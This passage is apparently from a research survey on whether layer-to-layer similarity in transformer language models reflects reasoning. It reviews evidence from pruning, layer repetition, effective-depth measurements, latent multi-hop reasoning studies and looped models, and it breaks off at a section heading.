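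The layers were compared by CKA at three checkpoints, using the last token of each of 15,000 texts the models hadn't seen. At the early checkpoint, nearly all layers were highly similar in all four models. Later, the similarity between distant layers fell and the layers formed separate blocks. The blocks were clearest in the model that started with logic, with lower CKA scores at their boundaries.

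This development is hard to reconcile with the process reading, which predicts more stability after training. It fits the change reading better, at least for distant layers, and agrees with the decline in linearity that Razzhigaev and colleagues observed during pretraining. But the plain copying baseline doesn't fully explain the early maps. If the updates were equal and unrelated, the CKA between the first and last of 14 layers would be only 0.13. The early models may have had much smaller updates, or a few shared directions may have dominated every layer. A map of each model before its first step of English training would help distinguish these possibilities.

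The model that started with logic also scored highest on a set of 17 elementary language tasks, averaging 87.4 percent against 77.3 percent for the model that started from random weights. Greater differences between layers therefore accompanied better performance. But Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with symbolic training reached 80 percent, which excludes any task that only the model started from random weights learned. They also did not test reasoning in natural language. Each full-length result comes from a single training run, although shorter runs with three random seeds produced very similar CKA maps.

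The clearer blocks may not mean that the model divides its work into clearer stages. In its middle and upper layers, the logic version also concentrated its variance in the fewest directions. Nguyen and colleagues found that bright CKA blocks in image networks could come from a single dominant component shared by a few inputs. Recomputing the maps without each layer's largest components would show whether the blocks here have the same cause.

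## Testing what a stable layer does by removing or repeating it

A depth profile shows which layers barely change the hidden state, but not how much the model depends on them. Researchers test this by removing a layer or running it more than once, then measuring the model's performance.

### Pruning by similarity

Removing layer $l$ means passing $h_l$ to the next layer in place of $h_{l+1}$. If the two states are nearly identical, the next layer receives nearly its usual input, so the removed layer seems dispensable. Adjacent-layer similarity became a popular guide to pruning for this reason. It also takes little compute, because one pass over a sample of texts is enough to score every layer.

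*ShortGPT* ranked layers this way in 2024 and concluded that large language models contain many redundant ones. Gromov and colleagues removed the blocks of layers whose input and output were most alike, then "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning. In Llama-2-70B, accuracy on MMLU held up after the first removals, but accuracy fell immediately on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible next sentence. Gromov and colleagues suggested that reasoning, unlike answering factual questions, needs the deeper layers to compute intermediate steps. If so, layers that look stable may still be doing the work that the process reading attributes to them.

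### How a tiny update can decide the answer

The inference behind pruning fails if later layers respond strongly to a small difference in their input. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* proves that the most extreme case of this is possible. Its "cosine-similarity score" is 1 minus the average cosine, so a low score means a stable layer.

By the theorem, for any set of distinct inputs with known answers and any positive number ε, one can build a Transformer that answers every input correctly and has a middle layer with a score of exactly ε, the lowest of all its layers. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no cosine is high enough to guarantee that a layer is safe to remove.

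In the construction, later layers amplify the stable layer's small change, which the paper calls a snowball effect. Other layers make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the prediction, so they look more important than they are.

A toy model with three layers shows both. Its state starts at (10, −0.05, 0), and its answer is correct if the second coordinate ends up positive.

| Layer | What it does | State afterwards | Cosine of input and output | Answer without this layer |
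|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds 0.1 to the second coordinate | (10, 0.05, 0) | 0.99995 | Wrong |
| B | Multiplies the second coordinate by 100 | (10, 5, 0) | 0.90 | Right, but by a small margin |
| C | Adds 10 to the third coordinate | (10, 5, 10) | 0.75 | Right |

Pruning by similarity would remove layer A first, although it is the only layer the correct answer depends on. Layer C rotates the state the most but contributes nothing to that answer.

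### Removing layers from OLMo, Mistral and Pythia

A theorem about specially built models doesn't show that trained ones behave this way, so the researchers also removed layers from OLMo, Mistral and Pythia, one at a time. They scored each layer by the share of the model's accuracy above chance that its removal destroyed:

$$1 - \frac{\max(\text{accuracy without the layer} - \text{chance},\ 0)}{\max(\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{chance},\ 0)}$$

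The result is 0 if removal changes nothing, 1 if it leaves the model at chance, and negative if the model improves.

Layer 16 of OLMo shows the clearest mismatch between how little a layer turns the hidden state and how much accuracy depends on it. Removing it cut accuracy by 66 percent on average across ten datasets, and to chance level on a set of difficult science questions. The researchers interpret this as a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify the missing update. Removal alone doesn't show this, since later layers may instead fail because their input is unfamiliar. Tracking how the removal changes each later layer, as Csordás and colleagues do in their skipping experiments, would test the explanation more directly. The average over tokens could also hide a large turn at a few important tokens.

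Across the 28 middle layers and all ten datasets, the correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in accuracy after its removal was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Removing layers that turn the state more therefore tended to reduce accuracy more, as the change reading predicts. But the score accounts for only 21, 5 and 2 percent of the variation in these accuracy changes (the squared correlations). Combining the datasets probably weakens the correlations, because the loss of accuracy varies a lot between tasks, while the cosine score hardly varies.

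Cosine similarity also gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases, and the error was substantial in 53.6 percent. The larger figure overstates the problem, because with 28 layers even a good measure would often be off by a place or two. Random ranks would be wrong in 96.4 percent of cases, off by more than four places in 70 percent, and off by more than seven in 54 percent.

How the effect of removing a layer differs between tasks matters more for the question of reasoning. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41 percent on MathInstruct, a set of math problems, and by about 1 percent on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Without layer 23, Mistral got about 25 percent better on the math problems and about 6 percent worse on the programming tasks. The cosine similarity profile is nearly the same for every dataset, so it can't show which layers a particular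 kind of problem depends on.

### What pruning results show about reasoning

The same researchers repeated Gromov and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3 8B. When they pruned by cosine similarity, the pattern was the same: MMLU accuracy was stable at first, while HellaSwag and GSM8K accuracy declined. They then chose layers by how much accuracy each removal lost on the task's training problems, recalculating after every removal. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75 percent with 22 percent of the layers gone, and GSM8K accuracy fell little after two removals. Some of the early damage to reasoning under cosine pruning therefore came from the choice of layers.

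Fine-tuning a model after pruning, called healing, makes the results harder to interpret because the remaining layers may learn to replace the removed ones. Good performance after healing therefore doesn't show that the removed layers did nothing. When the researchers removed a quarter of the layers and then fine-tuned, the methods for choosing layers performed similarly, and even random removal was competitive. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, choosing by accuracy scored 60.5 and choosing by cosine scored 59.6. The choice mattered more when they removed half the layers, with scores of 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine and 20.5 for random removal.

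Whole layers may also be too coarse a unit. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* removed half of the attention sublayers from LLaMA-3-70B, which reduced performance by only 1.8 percent, whereas removing MLPs severely damaged performance. Attention sublayers also look redundant in models with random weights, partly because their outputs are small. These results support the copying interpretation for attention, but a high similarity score for a whole layer doesn't mean its MLP can be removed too.

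### The layers that mathematics depends on

In some models, a few layers matter far more for mathematics than the rest. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) switched off one layer at a time by setting its weights to zero. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder problems. Without some very early layers, neither model could write coherent text. Apart from those, the critical layers for mathematics were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing such layers cut accuracy by 60 to 80 percent. Qwen still wrote fluent text without layer 23, so its drop in accuracy wasn't due to a general breakdown.

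They also tested versions of each model after instruction tuning, after training on a stronger model's reasoning, and after reinforcement learning. The same layers remained critical in these versions and at all five levels of problem difficulty. Post-training evidently improved the models' mathematics without changing which layers it depended on.

On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no layer stood out, and the largest losses were between 10 and 30 percent. Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning needs specialized layers and factual recall doesn't. Answer length may explain part of this contrast. If removing one layer causes an error in 1 percent of steps and removing another causes an error in 5 percent, accuracy on one-step answers is 99 and 95 percent. On twenty-step solutions in which any error is fatal, it is 82 and 36 percent. A modest difference between layers can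 therefore make one look critical when the task requires a long answer. A factual task with equally long answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

Nepal and colleagues also examined how the critical layers change the hidden states. At each layer, they sorted the states of a prompt's tokens into clusters and compared these with the clusters at the first layer. For mathematics, the agreement fell sharply at layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, ranges that include the critical layers. For factual questions, it hardly fell. This fits the change reading better than the process reading. However, the comparison used a single prompt of 14 problems and their solutions, and it measured change since the first layer rather than change at each layer. Nepal and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

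### Choosing an answer and writing one

A layer can look unimportant or essential depending on how researchers score the model. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU in three ways. Two of the tests compared only the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, and in those tests only removing the earliest layers had much effect. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle or deep layers also lowered its score substantially.

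Song and colleagues attribute the extra damage to multi-step reasoning and consistency over long text. But all three tests used the same questions. The model may have used its written text to reason, or it may have known the answer and failed to give it in the required form.

This makes the contrast between MMLU and GSM8K in pruning studies harder to interpret, because GSM8K requires a written solution and MMLU can be scored from the answer options. But format can't be the whole explanation, because HellaSwag is also multiple-choice and performance on it declined as soon as pruning began in Gromov and colleagues' results.

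Song and colleagues found that removing certain layers from Qwen3-8B lowered its GSM8K accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most damaging to remove. Removing a single attention head in layer 35 could lower accuracy by about 60 points, and they describe such heads as reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the last layer, so its importance can't come from passing intermediate results to later layers. It may be important for producing the next token of the solution, which the model then uses in later passes.

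### A diffusion model that tolerates skipping

Stable layers are more dispensable in at least one diffusion language model. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared three models in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*. Qwen2.5-7B is autoregressive, meaning it generates one token after another. LLaDA-8B was trained from the start to fill in a whole sequence over several rounds. Dream-7B started as a copy of Qwen2.5 and was then trained as a diffusion model.

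In LLaDA, the cosine similarity between adjacent layers stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and Dream's profile closely followed Qwen2.5's. The researchers then skipped the layers with the highest similarity, but never two in a row. The table shows the share of its GSM8K accuracy that each model kept.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-7B-base | Dream-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
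|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 101% | 91% | 82% |
| 4 | 94% | 68% | 18% | 42% |
| 6 | 94% | 22% | 4% | 6% |

Similarity helped identify which layers LLaDA could skip. Skipping six layers at random kept 77 percent of its accuracy on GSM8K and 36 percent on HumanEval, a programming test, while choosing the layers by similarity kept 94 and 83 percent. Many of LLaDA's stable layers therefore contribute little to solving these problems, which makes it hard to treat a stable stretch as a sign of reasoning.

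With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94 percent of its GSM8K accuracy when no two skipped layers were adjacent, but only 40 percent without that rule. Small updates can add up over a run of stable layers, and skipping the run removes all of them.

Similarity between layers was less useful for comparing models. Dream's similarity profile resembled Qwen's, but when four layers were skipped, Dream's base version kept more accuracy than Qwen and its instruction-tuned version kept less. LLaDA's tolerance for skipped layers may also have other causes. It processes the sequence in up to 32 rounds, which could give it chances to compensate for a missing layer, and it was the only model of its kind in the comparison.

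### Training a model to repeat its stable block

If a layer gradually improves the hidden state, running it again should continue the improvement. For example, a layer that closes 30 percent of the gap between the current state and a better one would close 51 percent in two passes. Repeating a layer that adds nothing would have no effect.

Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025), in *Encode, Think, Decode*, used angular distance to choose which layers to repeat. In the 16-layer model OLMo-2 1B, the distance between neighboring layers falls quickly at first, levels off, and rises again near the end. Kneedle, an algorithm that finds the bend in a curve, placed the first boundary after layer 7. Applied backward from the last layer, it separated off the final five. The four layers in between became the "thinking" block, which is the part that gets repeated.

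The first boundary can appear without a learned division of labor. In its basic form, Kneedle picks the point farthest from a straight line between the ends of the curve. For sixteen unrelated updates of equal size, that would be the fifth point. This baseline of unrelated updates doesn't explain the rise at the end.

Koishekenov and colleagues then repeated the model's last training stage, of 50 billion tokens, with the block running several times. The comparison model received the same data without the repetition. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

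| Passes through the block | GSM8K | MATH | Factual knowledge | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.05 | 4.57 | 37.55 | 52.19 |
| 2 | 51.10 | 5.45 | 38.10 | 56.14 |
| 3 | 54.36 | 6.22 | 37.55 | 56.07 |
| 4 | 55.50 | 3.73 | 37.74 | 57.76 |
| 5 | 56.56 | 4.33 | 38.23 | 58.50 |

The gain on GSM8K is substantial, and the flat results for factual knowledge suggest that the extra passes help with something other than recall. The evidence from MATH is weak, because the reported 36 percent improvement is only 1.65 percentage points, and the model did worse with four or five passes than without repetition. The benefit also doesn't closely follow how much reasoning a task requires. Reading comprehension improved by 6.3 points, while BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of tasks that often require several steps, improved by only 1.7.

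The choice of layers mattered less for mathematics than the method implies. Running the middle twelve layers twice takes as much computation as running the four chosen layers four times, and the average math scores were 29.27 for the twelve layers and 29.62 for the four. The four-layer block had a clearer advantage on exams in many subjects, scoring 50.18 against 47.58. When the researchers moved this block, the original position was best for mathematics, but an earlier one was best for reading comprehension. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) also trained models to repeat different four-layer blocks and found that the best blocks were usually in the middle of the model.

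These gains show that the middle layers can learn to use extra passes well, but not what the layers did before that training.

### Repeating layers without retraining

Repeating layers after a model has been trained tests its existing computation more directly, but the gains are smaller and less reliable. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran each block of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times on a test of ambiguous pronouns, and every version did worse than the original model. Averaging the repeated states with the original state prevented most of the damage. With averaging, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 25.0 to at most 26.4 percent, a gain about as large as the margin of error. Random noise of the same size as the change in the states gave 24.8 percent, so the direction of the change may matter, but the difference is too small to be sure.

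Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, repeated nine layers of Qwen3-8B without further training. Accuracy rose from 89.4 to 91.4 percent on GSM8K and from 76.0 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500, but neither gain was statistically significant. In separate tests of models trained to loop, only the smallest model beat an identically trained model without the loop.

Stable layers aren't always the best ones to repeat. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) repeated single attention layers in four Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. On ten language and reasoning tasks, running a layer from the first tenth of the network one extra time raised scores by 8.8 percent on average. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers usually made the model worse. The gains are relative to small models' scores, and some tasks had fewer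 than 100 questions. Still, early layers usually change the hidden state most, so these results don't support a special benefit from repeating stable ones.

The best-known results come from David Ng, who calls his method "Repeat Your Self". He ran seven middle layers of a fine-tuned Qwen2-72B twice, and the resulting model ranked first on a public leaderboard. Its model card, *RYS XLarge*, reports gains of 17.72 percent on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, and 8.16 percent on hard math problems, but a loss of 2.05 percent on following instructions. Ng used other tests to choose which layers to repeat, so the leaderboard result doesn't come from picking the layers that scored best on the leaderboard's own questions.

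In his follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng searched for blocks of layers to repeat in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. He screened thousands of arrangements on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 questions about emotions in social situations, then tested 397 of them on larger sets of 120 and 139 questions. Four arrangements offered the best trade-off between size and performance, and all four repeated layers in the middle of the network. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeating layers 26 to 33 raised the arithmetic score by 0.028 and the emotion score by 0.101. Repeating layer 33 alone raised them by 0.018 and 0.095.

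Ng interprets this as evidence for a compact circuit that performs a complete reasoning operation. But most of the gain came from repeating one layer and was in judging emotions, and the arithmetic questions covered only products and roots. The search was also noisy. When he repeated single layers on the 16 emotion questions, the largest gain was 0.013, far below the gain from repeating layer 33 on the larger set.

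*RYS on small language models*, a small replication, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and reported the best block for each. At 8 billion parameters, the best of 117 blocks raised a reasoning score by 23.5 percent and slightly lowered an emotion score. At 1.7 billion, mathematics improved by 9.1 percent and reasoning fell by 6 percent. In the 32-billion-parameter model, only one of 63 blocks improved all three scores, compared with about eight if the scores had risen and fallen at random. The replication doesn't report retesting the best blocks on new questions, so some of their gains may be luck.

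### Whether the gains point to reasoning

A reliable gain from repeating stable layers would be evidence that they aren't idle, but weaker evidence for the process reading. Ng suggests a simpler explanation, that middle layers can be repeated because their inputs and outputs are similar enough for the model to loop back without disrupting the next layer. Stability could therefore determine where repetition is safe, but not show what the layers compute.

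Gains from repetition also don't distinguish structured processing from gradual refinement. On its second pass, a block might use the first result to compute the next step, or it might only make the same estimate more accurate. Comparing repetition of the whole block with repetition of each layer in place helps separate these possibilities, because the early layers receive the later layers' output only when the whole block is repeated.

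*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) made this comparison in a 28-layer model trained to loop. On problems that need longer reasoning, repeating a nine-layer block as a group raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. Repeating layers in place raised it by only 0.8 to 1.7 points, even though this moved the hidden state at least twice as far. Accuracy depended more on the order of computation than on how far the hidden state moved, which favors structured processing in that model. Ng's result for layer 33 supports the opposite view, because repeating that one layer in place gave most of the benefit.

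## Testing whether harder problems use more layers

Researchers can also vary the problem while keeping the network the same. To work out (2 + 3) × 4 − 5 step by step in a single pass, a model must add before it can multiply, and multiply before it can subtract. Each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so a four-step problem solved this way should need more successive layers than a two-step problem, and its last steps should happen deeper in the network.

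### Which layers build on one another

Csordás and colleagues began by asking which layers depend on earlier ones at all. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems, ran it again with one layer skipped, and compared the updates of all later layers. If $\bar u_l$ is the update of layer $l$ when the earlier layer is missing, the effect of the skip is

$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar u_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}$$

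They took the maximum across all tokens and problems because a layer may compose results only in the rare cases that require it.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the updates made by later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the model's predictions about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers make important but mostly independent adjustments to the prediction.

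Part of this contrast may come from the small size of the late updates. If an update is 5 percent as long as the state and at right angles to it, removing it turns the next layer's input by only about 3 degrees. A fairer comparison would remove an equally small part of an early layer's update. Still, the same small changes altered the predictions, so size alone probably doesn't explain the later layers' weak response.

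In a second version, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network now had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. They infer that late layers don't compute intermediate results for later tokens to reuse.

However, this version favors early layers, because later tokens can use a result computed at layer 70 only in the ten layers that remain. The text was also fixed. During generation, late layers influence later tokens mainly by determining which token the model writes next, and fixed text prevents this.

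In a third test, the researchers looked for direct connections between layers by subtracting one layer's update from the input of a later layer, without letting the change spread through the layers in between. Some pairs of layers interacted strongly, including some that weren't close together. One layer can therefore write a result that a much later layer reads, without the layers in between changing it. This is compatible with a smooth depth trajectory, but the smoothness doesn't show which layers are connected.

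Qwen 3 32B behaved differently from the other models. Its early layers seemed to work independently of one another, and it began to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40. The division between a first half of layers that composes and a second half that refines therefore does not hold for every model.

### Erasing tokens and scoring depth

To see whether later steps happen in later layers, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state that carries no specific information. If the answer changes, the model was still using that token's information at that depth. On an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B used all the tokens about equally until the middle of the network, and the numbers needed for later steps did not stay important for longer. The results were less clear for a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts, but replacing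 states in the second half of the network again had little effect. Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but they also used about the same number for every step.

Erasure shows when the model stops reading a token, but the model may keep using what it read. For example, it could copy every number to the last position by layer 16, then do the calculation there in later layers. The skipping experiments make a long chain of steps in the late layers less likely, since those layers hardly depended on one another.

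The researchers then summarized many problems with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score is 10.5 if only layers 1 to 20 matter and they matter equally, and 20.5 if the same is true of layers 1 to 40. The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, with 20 problems tested at each level. It also stayed flat as the number of hops increased in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain up to four facts, with 20 questions tested at each number of hops.

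This is good evidence that harder problems don't shift most of the computation to deeper layers. It is weaker evidence that no composition takes place. If layers 1 to 40 were equally important for every question, and one extra hop doubled the importance of layer 30, the score would rise only from 20.5 to 20.7, which would be hard to detect with 20 questions. The score also counts only effects on future tokens, so it misses a chain of steps that takes place at one token and produces the next word.

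The flat score fits their linear maps between two Qwen 2.5 models, in which layers matched best at the same relative depth.

### Effective depth on easy and hard tasks

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended these measurements to twelve models based on Qwen 2.5. They defined effective depth as the layer where a model appears to switch from composing features to refining its prediction, and used three methods to locate it. They tested the models on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a high-school mathematics contest. The table shows the results for a 48-layer model and for a version of it trained on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

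| Sign of the switch | Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between update and state turns positive | Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| | R1-distilled version | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | Qwen2.5-14B | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| | R1-distilled version | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| Overlap with the final top five tokens exceeds 0.3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 45 | 45 | 45 |
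| | R1-distilled version | 44 | 44 | 44 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more layers for harder tasks, and that training on long reasoning doesn't make each forward pass deeper. The numbers mostly support this, although in five of the six models with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the cosine measure moves three or four layers deeper between HellaSwag and AIME24. That shift may come from the difference between everyday text and mathematics, because there is no consistent change between GSM8K and AIME24.

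The layer where the switch appears varies much more between the three measures than between tasks. On the same model and task, the measures place it anywhere from layer 27 to layer 45. They can also be unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For the smallest distilled model, the KL measure gives layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24. None of the measures counts the steps the model takes. Two problems could both have a switch at layer 30 even if the model composed four results before it on one problem and none on the other.

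The distilled models instead seem to do their additional reasoning by writing more intermediate steps, since each token they write gives them another pass through their layers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to reasoning written out as text (chain of thought) rather than to more reasoning in a single pass.

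### Models trained from scratch on arithmetic

Csordás and colleagues also trained models from scratch on arithmetic problems and repeated the erasure experiment. All of these models used more layers for later steps of the calculation, so the flat results don't come from a limit of the Transformer architecture. The effect was clearer in MoEUT, which reuses the same layers at several depths, and clearer still when the models learned to predict only the answers and not the questions. The researchers suggest that trying to predict the questions, which are unpredictable, takes up capacity that a model could otherwise use for the calculation.

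This evidence comes from four examples inspected by hand. Using more depth also didn't guarantee better results. When the models were trained to predict only answers, MoEUT solved 63 percent of multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, compared with 48 percent for a standard Transformer. When both were also trained to predict questions, MoEUT solved 36 percent and the standard model 41 percent.

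Fine-tuning an existing language model had much less effect. After 10,000 training steps on the same kind of arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B had a higher measured depth, but the increase came only from the last one or two tokens before the answer. The numbers in the problem still stopped affecting the answer at about the same layer as before. So a Transformer can learn to put later steps in later layers, but ordinary pretraining may lead it to another solution that fine-tuning doesn't easily replace.

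### Finding intermediate answers inside one pass

Other researchers look for the intermediate answer itself. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must first identify John Lennon (the "bridge entity") and then recall whom he married. They found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers and answer the full question in later ones. A model that has learned both facts can therefore still fail if it identifies Lennon only after the layers that store the second fact.

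Causal evidence supports this account. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that moving a state from a later layer back to an earlier one improves performance on such questions. The moved state already contains the bridge entity and has more layers left for the second hop.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes circuits that span several layers, including one for addition. Csordás and colleagues accept that such mechanisms exist, but note that each one typically builds a single high-level operation from low-level parts. A model that composes freely would need to use the same mechanism sometimes to produce its output directly and sometimes to feed a result into another high-level mechanism, and they know of no case in which a model does this.

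The order of hops is also less regular than the Lennon example suggests. Liu and colleagues took MQuAKE questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, extracted hidden states from different layers, and inserted each state into a separate prompt that led the model to describe its contents. They recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared, at both the name the question starts from and the question's last token.

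| Hops in the question | First bridge entity, at the starting name | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the final answer, as expected. On four-hop questions, the final answer was readable before the first bridge entity, which rules out a strict hop-by-hop sequence. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, at several tokens, and that later attention layers select among them. An answer readable at layer 4 may also be little more than a guess, since the wording of a question can narrow the options to a handful, as when it asks for a continent.

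Guessing and memorization are a problem for all such tests. If a training text mentioned the first and last entities of a chain together, the model can skip the middle. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

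*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) removes the problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This may be because fine-tuning stores an invented fact only in certain layers, so the fact may no longer be available once the model has resolved the first hop. Pretraining may have stored real facts at several depths.

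Even models built to reason in their hidden states can take shortcuts. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) studied a version of GPT-2 that feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a word. The task was to decide which of two points one can reach by following the connections in a network. Over ten epochs of training, accuracy rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent, but the model's answers came to depend less on the connections. When the researchers edited a connection so that the other answer became correct, the share of originally correct answers that changed accordingly fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent over the same training.

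### Hops without written reasoning

Recent models can combine several facts without writing out intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The question templates have so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-hop and 34 percent of three-hop questions, compared with 9.7 and 3.9 percent for GPT-4. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

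Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 percent. (Its reasoning mode can't be switched off, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning affected the result.) Filler gives a model more positions to compute at, but the longest chain of computation from question to answer still can't exceed the network's number of layers. A harder problem can therefore take more computation without using more layers.

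OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts each and no reasoning tokens. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. One question started from a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model had to count the letters in that surname and give the chemical element with the matching atomic number. Different versions identified the city more or less directly:

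| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls with every added hop. A model that runs out of layers would show this pattern, but so would one with some chance of error at each hop.

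### How both sets of results can hold

Depth scores and effective depth measure where most of the computation happens, while the multi-hop studies look for a specific intermediate result. In Llama 3 8B, both the bridge entity and the answer to a two-hop question were readable within the first third of the network, on average. A short chain of reasoning can fit inside the layers that the model uses for every problem, without changing the overall profile.

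Models can also handle extra hops by working across tokens instead of layers. If a model recalls facts about the last hop at the end of the question while it resolves the first hop at the beginning, a four-hop question doesn't need twice the depth of a two-hop question. This would also explain why the expected order doesn't hold on longer questions.

The remaining disagreement is about long chains. An ordinary Transformer has different weights at each layer, so a fact stored in layer 10 isn't available at layer 20 unless training has stored it there too. That makes it hard to learn a general procedure for chaining hops, and it may be why earlier models failed at four hops even when they had plenty of layers left.

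A chain of two or three reasoning hops might have no effect on layer-to-layer stability, because adding a bridge entity to the internal representation may take only a small update.

### Models that loop one block

Looped models apply the same layers several times in one pass through the network, so the facts and operations stored there become available again. They also provide the clearest case in which high similarity means that computation has ended. If $F$ is the looped block and $e$ the embedded input, the state reaches a fixed point $h^*$ when

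$$h^* = F(h^*, e)$$

Another loop then changes nothing, and the cosine between successive loops is 1.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems and compared the state after each loop with the state after 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to looping all settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) also found that the state and the attention patterns changed less with each loop in Huginn and four sizes of Parcae. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged once its state changes by less than 2 percent per loop, and finds that tokens later in the sequence can converge before earlier ones. An average over tokens may therefore mix converged tokens with ones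 that are still changing.

Comparing neighboring layers can miss this convergence. Blayney and colleagues prove that when the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it reaches its own fixed point, so the state repeats the same cycle in every loop. Suppose the first of two layers turns the state by 60 degrees and the second turns it back. The cosine between neighboring layers is then 0.5 in every loop, while the cosine between the same layer's states in successive loops is 1. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) finds a related pattern in Ouro, where the state's similarity to the final state drops sharply at the start of each loop and recovers during it.

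A looped model can also appear to converge only because its state keeps growing. Blayney and colleagues found this in untrained pre-norm models that don't receive the original input again at each loop. The state vector grew so large that further updates barely changed its direction. They call this an "illusion of convergence".

Genuine convergence in direction doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained small language models in which each of six layers runs several times in a row. One version was always trained with two runs per layer. When each layer ran six times instead, the cosine similarity between the last two states averaged 0.997, but the prediction loss rose from 2.92 to 3.75. The state was settling in a direction that the output layer hadn't been trained to decode. A version trained with two to four runs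 was just as stable with eight runs, and its loss was only 0.04 above its best value.

### Counting loops instead of measuring similarity

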